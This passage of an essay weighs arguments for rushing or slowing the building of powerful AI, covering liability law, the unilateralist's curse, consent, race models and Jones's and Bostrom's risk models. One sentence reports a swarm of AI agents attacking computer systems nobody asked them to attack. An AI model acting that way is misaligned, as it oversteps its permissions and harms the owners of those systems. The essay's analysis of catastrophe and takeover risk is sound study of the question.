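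Limited liability doesn't by itself prove that developers take too many risks. We also have to compare the share of the gains they keep with the share of the losses they bear. But this doesn't help Goetz's rule, because anyone who counts the benefits to other people as a reason to build must also count the harms to other people as a reason not to.

### Making developers answer for the losses

Several lawmakers want developers to bear more of the harm. A draft of the SAFE AI Act, which members of the US Congress released in December 2026, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. In October, Representative Lori Trahan had proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties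 to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The EU dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, and Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

A liability law can help victims win in court, but it can't make a company pay more than it has. In the example above, a company with $20 billion would release the model even if every victim were certain to win.

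*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines two ways to deal with this. A government could restrict a dangerous activity to companies with enough assets, but this may shut out some small companies that ought to be allowed in. Or it could require insurance. Insurance improves safety if the insurer can observe how careful the company is and set terms accordingly. If the insurer can't, the company has even less reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay.

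Trout favours requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer they own jointly. Such insurance could not cover extinction, but Trout argues that precautions against large disasters should also make extinction less likely, to the extent that the two share causes.

Nuclear power is a precedent, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares it with frontier AI (the most capable systems). The paper notes that capping what nuclear operators owe can get victims paid quickly but does not limit the harm an accident could do.

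For the worst outcomes, the useful measures are those that work before the harm, like the loan conditions that restrained the oil companies. The SAFE AI Act draft, for example, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary could also issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, without waiting the 18 months.

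### When any one team can act

Suppose the members of Goetz's maverick team have no interest in money, want only what is best for humanity, and would share equally in whatever happened. They could still be the wrong people to decide, because of how they came to be the ones acting.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several people with the same good intentions may each be able to take an action that affects everyone, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of its value. If any of them can act alone on that estimate, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

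Suppose launching an AI would be a mistake, and each competent team has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should launch. With one team, the chance of a mistaken launch is 10%. With five teams judging independently, the chance that at least one launches by mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and with twenty it is 88%, even though no team has become more reckless. If the five teams decided by majority vote instead, the chance would be less than 1%. Real teams read the same research and share many errors, so extra teams would add less risk than this, and a vote would remove less.

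Goetz's rule makes the curse much worse. Suppose five teams could each carry out the fast strategy, with success worth +100 and failure worth −100, as in the running example. Their estimates of the chance of success are 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. The careful strategy has an expected utility of −7.8, so a team using expected utility would launch only if it put the chance of success above 46%. One team would launch, even though launching has an expected utility of −54 at the average estimate of 23%. Under Goetz's rule, a team would launch if the fast strategy's total positive utility exceeded the careful strategy's, which is 2. Any chance of success above 2% is enough, so all five teams would launch.

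A maverick team is especially likely to have made an error of this kind, because it is acting on a judgment that others don't share. It thinks either that its machine is safer than others believe, or that the careful strategy is less likely to succeed. Before launching, it should ask why other well-meaning people with similar information have held back. It may have a good answer, such as a discovery that it can't safely share. If not, their reluctance is evidence that its estimate is too high.

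Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position share their information, adjust their estimates to allow for the curse, or defer to the group even when they still disagree. Deferring can be a mistake, because the lone dissenter may be right. The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block an action, since the most pessimistic person then decides.

Goetz could also object that the malicious team in Goertzel's story has no interest in deferring to anyone. If only the well-meaning teams hold back, the malicious one wins. That may be a reason for the well-meaning teams to decide together to move faster, but it doesn't make the most optimistic of them the right one to decide.

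### Could people consent to the gamble?

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery, which a patient can agree to even though it might be fatal. But the patient can also refuse, and the surgeon operates on nobody else. Developing an AI that might kill everyone is more like operating on the whole population, including healthy people who would rather not have the operation.

Requiring everyone's agreement would be unworkable, because some people would always refuse, and young children and future generations can't be asked. Waiting also imposes risks, including the deaths of people whom a successful AI might have saved, and it doesn't have unanimous agreement either. Giving every affected person a veto would therefore forbid both developing AI and waiting.

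We don't apply so strict a standard to ordinary risks. Drivers, for example, endanger pedestrians without asking them. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Traffic may pass this test, since most people travel by road and many laws restrain drivers. A secret AI project would have trouble passing it, because the people it endangered would have no say in the rules and no assurance of sharing in the gains.

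A decision by elected governments seems the most practical substitute for individual consent. I think it would make a gamble more legitimate than one company's decision would, especially if governments in many countries agreed. But a majority's authority has limits. Voters can legitimately accept a small risk of power station accidents on behalf of a minority who object, but it is much harder to believe that 60% of people could legitimately accept a substantial chance of a future worse than death on behalf of the other 40%.

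Consent also has to be informed. People told only about the fast strategy's 20% chance of a wonderful future would not have agreed to the other 80%, so nobody could get real consent by describing only the outcomes that Goetz's rule counts. It is unclear whether an informed public would consent. In a September 2026 poll that Franzen cites, 64% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. But critics have accused the polling firm of asking leading questions about AI, and people who expect a danger might still accept it for a large enough benefit.

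The plan in the SL4 exchange depended on secrecy, so Goetz's team could not ask permission first. Goetz would presumably answer that asking would alert the people he feared. Someone planning to overthrow a dictator can say the same, and may be right, because the dictator's subjects are already suffering and many would welcome the attempt. But Goetz's team would be acting against a tyranny that did not yet exist, on behalf of billions of people who might not expect one.

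## Is the careful strategy as hopeless as the argument needs?

Goetz's case for haste depends on the claims that careful AI development would almost always end below the zero level and that hasty development has more than a negligible chance of ending above it. If careful development is more likely to succeed than hasty development, and success is worth the same either way, even someone who follows Goetz's rule should be careful.

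### Putting probabilities on the three dates

Goertzel's condition for hurrying was Y < Z < X, meaning that a maverick team can finish an AI of unknown safety before someone malicious finishes a nasty one, but a careful team can't. Nobody knows these dates, so the useful quantity is r, the probability that the careful team finishes before the malicious developer.

Suppose careful AI succeeds 90% of the time if it comes first, and otherwise the malicious AI wins. Suppose also that the mavericks are sure to beat everyone, that all successes are equally good, and that all failures are equally bad. Care then succeeds with probability 0.9 × r. If haste succeeds with probability h, it is better whenever

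r < h / 0.9

| Chance that haste succeeds | Haste is better if careful AI's chance of coming first is below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 56% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 1% | 1% |

If the careful strategy has a 50% chance of success, anyone who thinks the race between careful and malicious AI is about even should hurry. If it has a 5% chance, only someone nearly sure that the careful team would lose should hurry. Goetz asked only for a "greater-than-epsilon" chance of success, which could mean any row of the table. The running example uses 2%, so on these assumptions careful AI would have to lose the race about 98% of the time to justify hurrying.

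The mavericks might lose the race too. Suppose they need 5 years, the careful team needs 15, and the malicious AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already. The mavericks then have a 77% chance of finishing in time, and the careful team has a 46% chance. Even if the mavericks' machine has a 50% chance of being safe, compared with 90% for the careful team's, haste succeeds 39% of the time and care succeeds 42% of the time. If the malicious AI's annual chance of arriving is 10%, haste succeeds 30% of the time and care 19%. Haste is the better strategy when that annual chance is above 5.7%, or above 25% if the mavericks' machine has only a 5% chance of being safe.

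The argument also works only if finishing first ends the contest. In Yudkowsky's old scenario, the first self-improving AI soon gains nearly absolute power, so a safe one could stop the malicious project. If AI improves more slowly, the mavericks may succeed and still face the malicious AI a year later. One key issue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage.

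### Where the 50% comes from

Goertzel's 50/50 came from the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each possibility. This works well for a die, because its six faces are physically alike, but badly when people can divide up the possibilities in more than one way.

Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 10 centimetres, and we know nothing else about them. If every length is equally likely, a cube has a 50% chance of having sides shorter than 5 centimetres. If instead every volume up to 1,000 cubic centimetres is equally likely, the chance is 12.5%, because a cube with 5-centimetre sides has a volume of 125 cubic centimetres. The principle gives no reason to prefer one answer over the other.

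The estimated chance of success with AI also depends on how the possibilities are divided. Giving equal probability to a good future and a bad one makes it 50%. Giving equal probability to a good future, extinction, tyranny and mass suffering makes it 25%. Spreading the probability evenly over every possible design for a mind makes it almost zero, if very few designs would treat people well. Yudkowsky argued along these lines in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, where he wrote of trying to explain "the smallness of the target in the search space". People answered by asking how he could be so sure they wouldn't win the lottery. Nobody thinks a lottery ticket has a 50% chance of winning just because it either wins or loses.

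Goertzel's version also applies the principle to only one side. It gives the mavericks even odds because what happens after a Singularity is "totally opaque to us lesser beings". But a Singularity launched by the people in power would be just as opaque, so they should get even odds too, and there would be no reason to hurry. Goertzel gives them much worse odds because he expects them to "screw things up". That is sensible, but it assumes that the builders' actions affect the outcome. If so, skipping the safety work should lower the mavericks' odds.

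Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

### The early arguments over haste and delay

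When other researchers told Yudkowsky that careless rivals would win anyway, he suspected that they found it easy to imagine a rival's success in the headlines but hard to imagine their own mistake killing everyone. He had once reasoned the same way, until he realized that he was "not being graded on a curve" and that even the best project in the field could be fatal.

This is a good reason to lower h, the chance that haste succeeds, but it doesn't show that waiting is better. If haste has a 5% chance of success, waiting has a 1% chance, and the failures are equally bad, haste is still the better bet.

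The reader who expected Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AGI raised a second difficulty: people who work on safety without a concrete design will probably miss important things. Someone replied, addressing this reader as Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, that reaching a bad outcome sooner has no benefit. Outcompeting other projects matters only for someone who can offer a better result. Another reader suggested that a finished safety theory might fit somebody else's nearly finished AGI. If so, the careful team doesn't have to build a whole machine before its rivals do, and X could be much shorter than it looks.

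rwallace (2009), in *Why safety is not safe*, came at the question from the opposite side, with a story set in the year 3009. A librarian travels by horse and cart and wonders why the great civilisation of the past disappeared. Nothing dramatic had destroyed it. rwallace compares this with the Chinese fleets that sailed as far as East Africa in the fifteenth century and had vanished by the sixteenth, for reasons historians still dispute. When one civilisation faltered, others used to carry on, but a globalised world may have no outsiders left to do so. On this view the chance to spread into space may be brief, and people notice the dangers of new technology far more readily than the dangers of going without it.

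The first person to reply to the essay called the dispute largely empirical. Getting the first AGI right matters more than anything else if it will quickly dominate the future, but speed matters more if AI is only a small danger and stagnation is a large one. Other readers argued at length about whether shortages of fuel and minerals could end industrial civilisation. One of them put the chance that scarcity would halve average incomes in many wealthy countries within fifty years at less than 1%.

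Stagnation is a reason not to delay forever, but it does little to support Goetz's argument. A delay of ten or twenty years is short next to the centuries in the story. The librarian's world also isn't worse than extinction. He lives a full life and dies in bed, so a careful strategy that ended there would have some positive utility, though much less than people had hoped.

In 2010 the debate turned to how dangerous an unproven AI would be. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, reconstructed the argument for near-certain disaster. In his reconstruction, someone builds an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design, and it probably improves itself very fast. The result probably has a mind unlike ours, with no reason to respect human values, which are complex and fragile, so it doesn't keep humans around. Goertzel agreed that the conclusion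 followed from the premises, but he did not accept the premises.

One reader defended Goertzel's optimism by arguing that a highly intelligent machine would need empathy to avoid missing endless opportunities to cooperate with people. Others replied that humans don't cooperate with bacteria. Someone then raised comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a party who is better at everything can gain from trade, since doing one job means not doing another. But countries that trade usually can't turn each other into raw materials. If an AI could gain 1 unit by trading with a town and 50 by using the town's land and matter for machines, it would gain more by destroying the town, unless it cared about the people there.

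That answer shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee safety, but it falls well short of showing that an unproven AI is almost surely fatal. Its designers might make it care about people to some degree, even without a proof. Goertzel's doubts don't establish a 50% chance of success either, because someone can deny that disaster is nearly certain and still put the chance of success at 10%.

In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Sotala and a co-author looked for a strategy between care and haste. They thought that developers with messy, practical designs would beat the Singularity Institute to AGI, so somebody should work on imperfect safety measures for those designs. They preferred a 40% chance of achieving a measure that offered "only a 40% promise of safety" to a 10% chance of complete safety. Multiplying the two 40% figures gives a 16% chance of safety.

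Yudkowsky replied that he had seen many ideas whose inventors thought they had a 40% chance of working, but which he knew had no chance. He argued that a self-improving AI might change itself a billion times. If each change carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of corrupting its goals, failure would be practically certain, so designers have to eliminate that kind of risk. He thought that people who settled for 40% would never examine the problem closely enough to see this. This is a serious objection to guessing at h, but it depends on his assumptions about how the AI improves. Sotala and his co-author wanted people to pursue both kinds of safety work, partly because nobody knew whether those assumptions were right.

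### How a race brings the dates forward

Goertzel's inequality treats the malicious AI's arrival date as fixed, but in a race it may depend on what everyone else is doing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and some maximum µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

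A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures enmity, and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose every team has safety s, and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team, while a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se, and the expected gain is ε × se/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to work, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

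s = µ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses total safety.

With µ = 1, two teams and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. The other figures below come from the formulas for teams that know more.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If each knows only its own | If everyone knows everything |
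|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous. If every team knows everything, the leader has to worry only about the team in second place. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and its safety level is s. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to that team. Letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity between the teams. The second team therefore gives up once the leader's safety falls to Δ/e. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.1, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1 to stay ahead, which means a 90% risk of disaster.

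Goetz thinks the malicious team's success would be worse than extinction, which corresponds to an enmity above 1, outside the table's range. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility but don't analyze it. Their simplest formula still works for enmities above 1. If two teams each have an enmity of 2, each chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. So a well-meaning team that fears its rival more is also more likely to cause a disaster itself.

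The model has no dates and no malicious team, but it suggests how haste could backfire. If the race takes some time, the teams repeatedly cut their precautions a little in response to each other. A malicious team that saw the mavericks speeding up would probably speed up too, so Z would come sooner. In the earlier example, the malicious AI had a 5% chance of arriving each year, and the chance of success was 42% with care and 39% with haste. If the mavericks' haste raises the malicious AI's annual chance of arriving to 10% during their five years of work, their chance of success falls to 30%.

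The mavericks could reply that they planned to work in secret, so nobody would react. That may have been plausible for a few programmers in 2006, but a project that needs data centres full of chips is harder to hide. The malicious team could also steal a copy of the mavericks' machine and have its AI on the day the mavericks finished.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the same criticism of races between countries. Supporters of racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that racing makes the other side more likely to race, and that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they seem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives less reason to hope for restraint. In its model, everyone suffers the same loss if an AI goes wrong, whoever built it. Fear of catastrophe therefore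 gives neither side a reason to let the other go first, and fear of coming second keeps both racing.

### Should careful developers stay in front?

Leading AI companies now publicly use a version of the maverick argument. In his November essay, Amodei argues that a careful company can make the industry safer by competing in it, because other companies copy its safety methods, and copy its practices when they see it attracting good staff. He denies that this means rushing to build a safe AI before anyone else builds an unsafe one. But he also opposes stopping, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is close to Goetz's fear.

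Amodei says a company has more influence over the others when it leads, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The argument works only if the leader's good example reduces the danger more than its speed increases it. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but nobody can observe how fast the others would have gone without Anthropic.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, also profits from leading. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says the word "frontier" "functions like a moat", because slowing everyone down would protect whoever is ahead. This motive is a reason to want outside evidence, though it doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong.

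### How likely do people think catastrophe is?

Estimates of the danger range widely. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that has proposed delaying superintelligence, puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% in a scenario where AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts within 18 months. It estimates that the chance would be about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

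In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) describes reading up on the subject and says that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years "is not an extreme position". Gowers is too uncertain to argue for any particular figure, but joined the advisory panel of a new safety institute because the stakes are high.

These estimates are judgments, and people who worry about AI are more likely to publish one. The estimates also cover different outcomes, since Hubinger's is for extinction while the AI Futures Project's also counts a permanent loss of control. Neither would include a tyranny that kept everyone alive and used a perfectly obedient AI.

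Still, they show how much depends on h. If 75% of hasty attempts ended in catastrophe and the rest went well, h would be 25%, and haste would be better only if careful AI had less than a 28% chance of coming first. If only 10% ended in catastrophe, h would be 90%, the same as for careful AI that came first, and being careful would gain nothing. But these estimates are for companies that do at least some safety work, and a team that ignored safety would probably do worse.

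So the case for haste weakens as estimates of the danger rise. This makes Goetz's rule awkward to use, because the rule is supposed to justify the gamble even when the fast strategy is very likely to fail.

### Can anyone slow the race?

The careful strategy could still be hopeless if nobody could slow the race long enough to do the work. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each gains from finishing early but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. Without a common rule, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that beats human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under the common rule that best serves the three companies together, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%.

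Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so the model doesn't test them. It also leaves out any malicious team. Adding one gives a rough test of Goetz's premise, and in this model the careful strategy is far from hopeless. The common rule adds 51 months and raises the chance of success from 25% to about 96%. If all failures are equally bad, the extra time is worth taking unless somebody outside the agreement has more than about a 27% chance per year of building a malicious AI first.

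But every company has to be careful. If only one slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, while leaving them free to race, is no substitute, because it reduces the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6%.

People in the industry have begun asking for a common rule. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow down now, because AI had started to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

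Amodei thinks that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He believes that with current models, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, careful work takes less time than people on SL4 feared. He wants every AI company to host outside evaluators, democratic countries to agree on limits to the speed of development, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably.

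The first official response did not limit how fast companies develop AI. On 29 September the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The audits may catch some dangerous systems, but each company still gains as much as before from going faster, so Gan's model predicts no slowdown.

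Companies that try to agree on a speed limit by themselves face a legal risk. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported that month. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse. Even if the suit fails, it gives companies a reason to avoid discussing speed with each other, and so makes voluntary care less likely to work.

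A law would avoid that problem, because companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves. Amodei's November essay proposes a law that includes limits on AI's ability to improve itself. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, according to Hashim and colleagues, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Neither bill has passed. Goertzel assumed that people in power would pay for fast and unsafe development. The accord fits that expectation fairly well, but the bills show that some lawmakers want the opposite.

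An American law would still not cover China. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. A hotline could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, and it gives the two governments some practice in working together, but it doesn't slow AI development. Until there is a limit that each country can check the other is keeping, American developers can argue that if they wait, a Chinese company will build the technology first.

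## Can expected utility itself favour the gamble, and what does risk aversion change?

Expected utility can favour building a dangerous AI even though it counts every bad outcome in full. Suppose extinction is worth zero and no outcome is worse. Total positive utility then has no negative utilities to leave out, so it equals expected utility, and both rules favour the gamble if success is valuable enough. For example, if life without AI is worth 50 and success is worth 100, both rules accept any chance of extinction below 50%.

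Several models of AI risk have this form. The highest acceptable chance of extinction ranges from under 1% to over 97%, depending on the assumptions. Most of that range comes from disagreement about how much people benefit from becoming much richer or living much longer.

### How long should people run the machine?

The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes everyone richer for as long as people run it, but that might kill them all. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year brings a probability δ of extinction. People choose T, the number of years to run it. If they start with consumption c₀, they end with

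c = c₀e^(gT)

and their chance of surviving is e^(−δT). To keep things simple, Jones treats all the growth and all the risk as arriving at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount every year forever. Death has a utility of zero, so people should choose the T that maximises

e^(−δT) × u(c)

where u(c) is the utility of a year of life at consumption c. The size of the population and the discount on future years multiply everything equally, so they don't affect the choice.

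Running the AI a little longer brings more growth but risks the loss of everything. To compare the two, Jones uses the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. People should keep going until v(c) reaches g/δ. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so v(c) is now about 6.

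Jones assumes growth of 10% a year, five times the usual American rate. He tries dangers of 1% and 2% a year, and says he made these figures up. People should stop when v reaches 10 if the danger is 1%, and when it reaches 5 if the danger is 2%. Since v is already 6, they should never start if the danger is 2%.

How much richer people must become before v rises from 6 to 10 depends on the utility function. Jones uses a standard one:

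u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

The number γ, which economists call relative risk aversion, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The constant ū makes life at today's standard better than death. With a danger of 1% a year, the best choices are these:

| γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
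|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. So it can be right to accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in return for a 55-fold rise in living standards. By comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

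The formula also implies that a safer AI can lead to a higher total extinction risk, because people should run it for so much longer. If the annual risk fell to 0.1%, people with log utility should run the AI for 940 years, with a total extinction risk of 61%. With γ at 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the annual risk.

People with different incomes would disagree as well. With γ at 2, someone who consumes $20,000 a year should want to run the AI even at a 2% annual risk, while someone who consumes $80,000 should refuse even at 1%. The richer person has more to lose by dying and gains less from growth.

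### Why a ceiling on utility makes people cautious

When γ is 2, the function that fits Jones's figures is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

where c is 1 today. A year of life is now worth 6. If people became ten times richer it would be worth 6.9, and infinite consumption would bring it only to 7. The best that wealth can do is add a sixth to the value of being alive, which isn't worth a large chance of death.

Jones uses this in a second model, where people either adopt the AI or don't, and adopting it carries a single risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. He models success as either growth of 10% a year or a singularity that delivers infinite consumption at once.

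If living standards would otherwise stay where they are, raising utility from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%. But people expect to get richer anyway, and in Jones's model this halves the acceptable risk to 7.1% for a singularity. The acceptable risk for 10% growth is 4.9%. With γ at 3, the acceptable risks are 2.6% for a singularity and 1.9% for 10% growth.

If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) reports that people's measured γ is around 1.5. With that value, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 17% for a singularity.

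The function is much less believable for poor people. Taken literally, 7 − 1/c gives negative utility to a year on less than a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700. Many people live on less than that and want to go on living. This doesn't matter in Jones's model, because consumption there only rises, but the function would be a bad way to find the zero level for Goetz's rule.

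### When the prize is a longer life

An AI that could speed up growth might also cure diseases. Jones supposes that it halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With 10% growth, the highest acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% if γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% if γ is 3.

Longer lives make so much difference because the ceiling doesn't limit the value of extra years. A second car adds less than the first, but in this model a year of life at age 150 is as good as one at 50, apart from the discount for being later. Halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 25% even if nobody became richer. Without discounting, it would justify a 50% risk, since people would be accepting a 50% chance of death in exchange for lives twice as long.

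A lower discount rate can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings a singularity but doesn't lengthen lives, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2, because extinction destroys more of what people care about. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. This figure is so high largely because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and with almost no discounting this growth dominates the calculation. In his version with a fixed number of births each year, doubling life expectancy justifies at most a 50% risk.

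harsimony objects that an AI able to double lifespans would surely affect births too, and rebuilds the model around population growth. The acceptable risk then rises in a straight line with the growth rate, so fast enough growth would justify a risk above 100%, which makes no sense. To fix this, harsimony makes extra people count for less when the population is already large. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk is 52% in the unfixed version, 36% if the value of a population rises with its logarithm, and 8% if it levels off faster. These versions disagree about how to value a bigger population, which economic data can't settle.

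### What is safety worth?

Jones leaves safety spending out of both models, and notes that it might be best to delay using the AI until people can't make it any safer. His figures still suggest how much safety is worth. He values the life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million, based on what people pay to avoid small risks of death. At that value, removing a 1% chance of extinction is worth about $100,000 to her, or two and a half years of her consumption, even if she doesn't care about future generations.

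This fits Jones's 2016 argument that a rich society may do best to slow its growth or direct research towards saving lives, because as people grow richer they value extra consumption less and survival more. Leopold Aschenbrenner extended the argument to extinction in 2020. According to Bostrom's summary, Aschenbrenner thought we might be living in a "time of perils", when people can build technologies that could destroy them but can't yet afford much protection. Faster growth could then make long-run survival more likely by getting people through that period sooner, even if it raised the danger in the meantime.

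### "If nobody builds it, everyone dies"

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence takes the potential benefit of longer life much further. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence would kill everyone. Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves a great deal.

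Bostrom's simplest model compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, people would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means any x below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%. The first figure therefore depends on superintelligence more or less abolishing ageing.

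In practice people can wait while researchers make the AI safer. Let P(t) be the chance of extinction if developers launch the AI after t years. A person's expected remaining years are then

40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−t/40) × (1 − P(t))

The first part is the life she can expect before the launch. The second is the life she can expect after it, multiplied by her chance of living to see the launch and by the chance that it succeeds. The table below shows some of the delays that maximise this total. In the last column, Bostrom counts each future year as worth 3% less than the one before.

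| Extinction risk if launched now | Yearly cut in that risk from safety work | Best delay | Best delay with a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 1% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 76 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

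In the fifth row, developers should launch an AI with a 50% chance of killing everyone, because safety work is so slow that waiting would lose more lives than it saved. That advice no longer holds with a 3% discount rate. A life of 1,400 years then counts as about 33 years and a life of 40 years as about 18, so the highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to 44%.

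Bostrom also adds risk aversion about length of life, using a function from research on health choices under which doubling a lifespan makes it only 1.67 times as good. Someone with this function would refuse a coin toss between doubling her remaining life and dying at once, as most people would. But 1,400 years is so much more than 40 that the limit falls only from 97% to about 93%. Because the function has no ceiling, its effect is much smaller than that of a γ of 2 in Jones's model.

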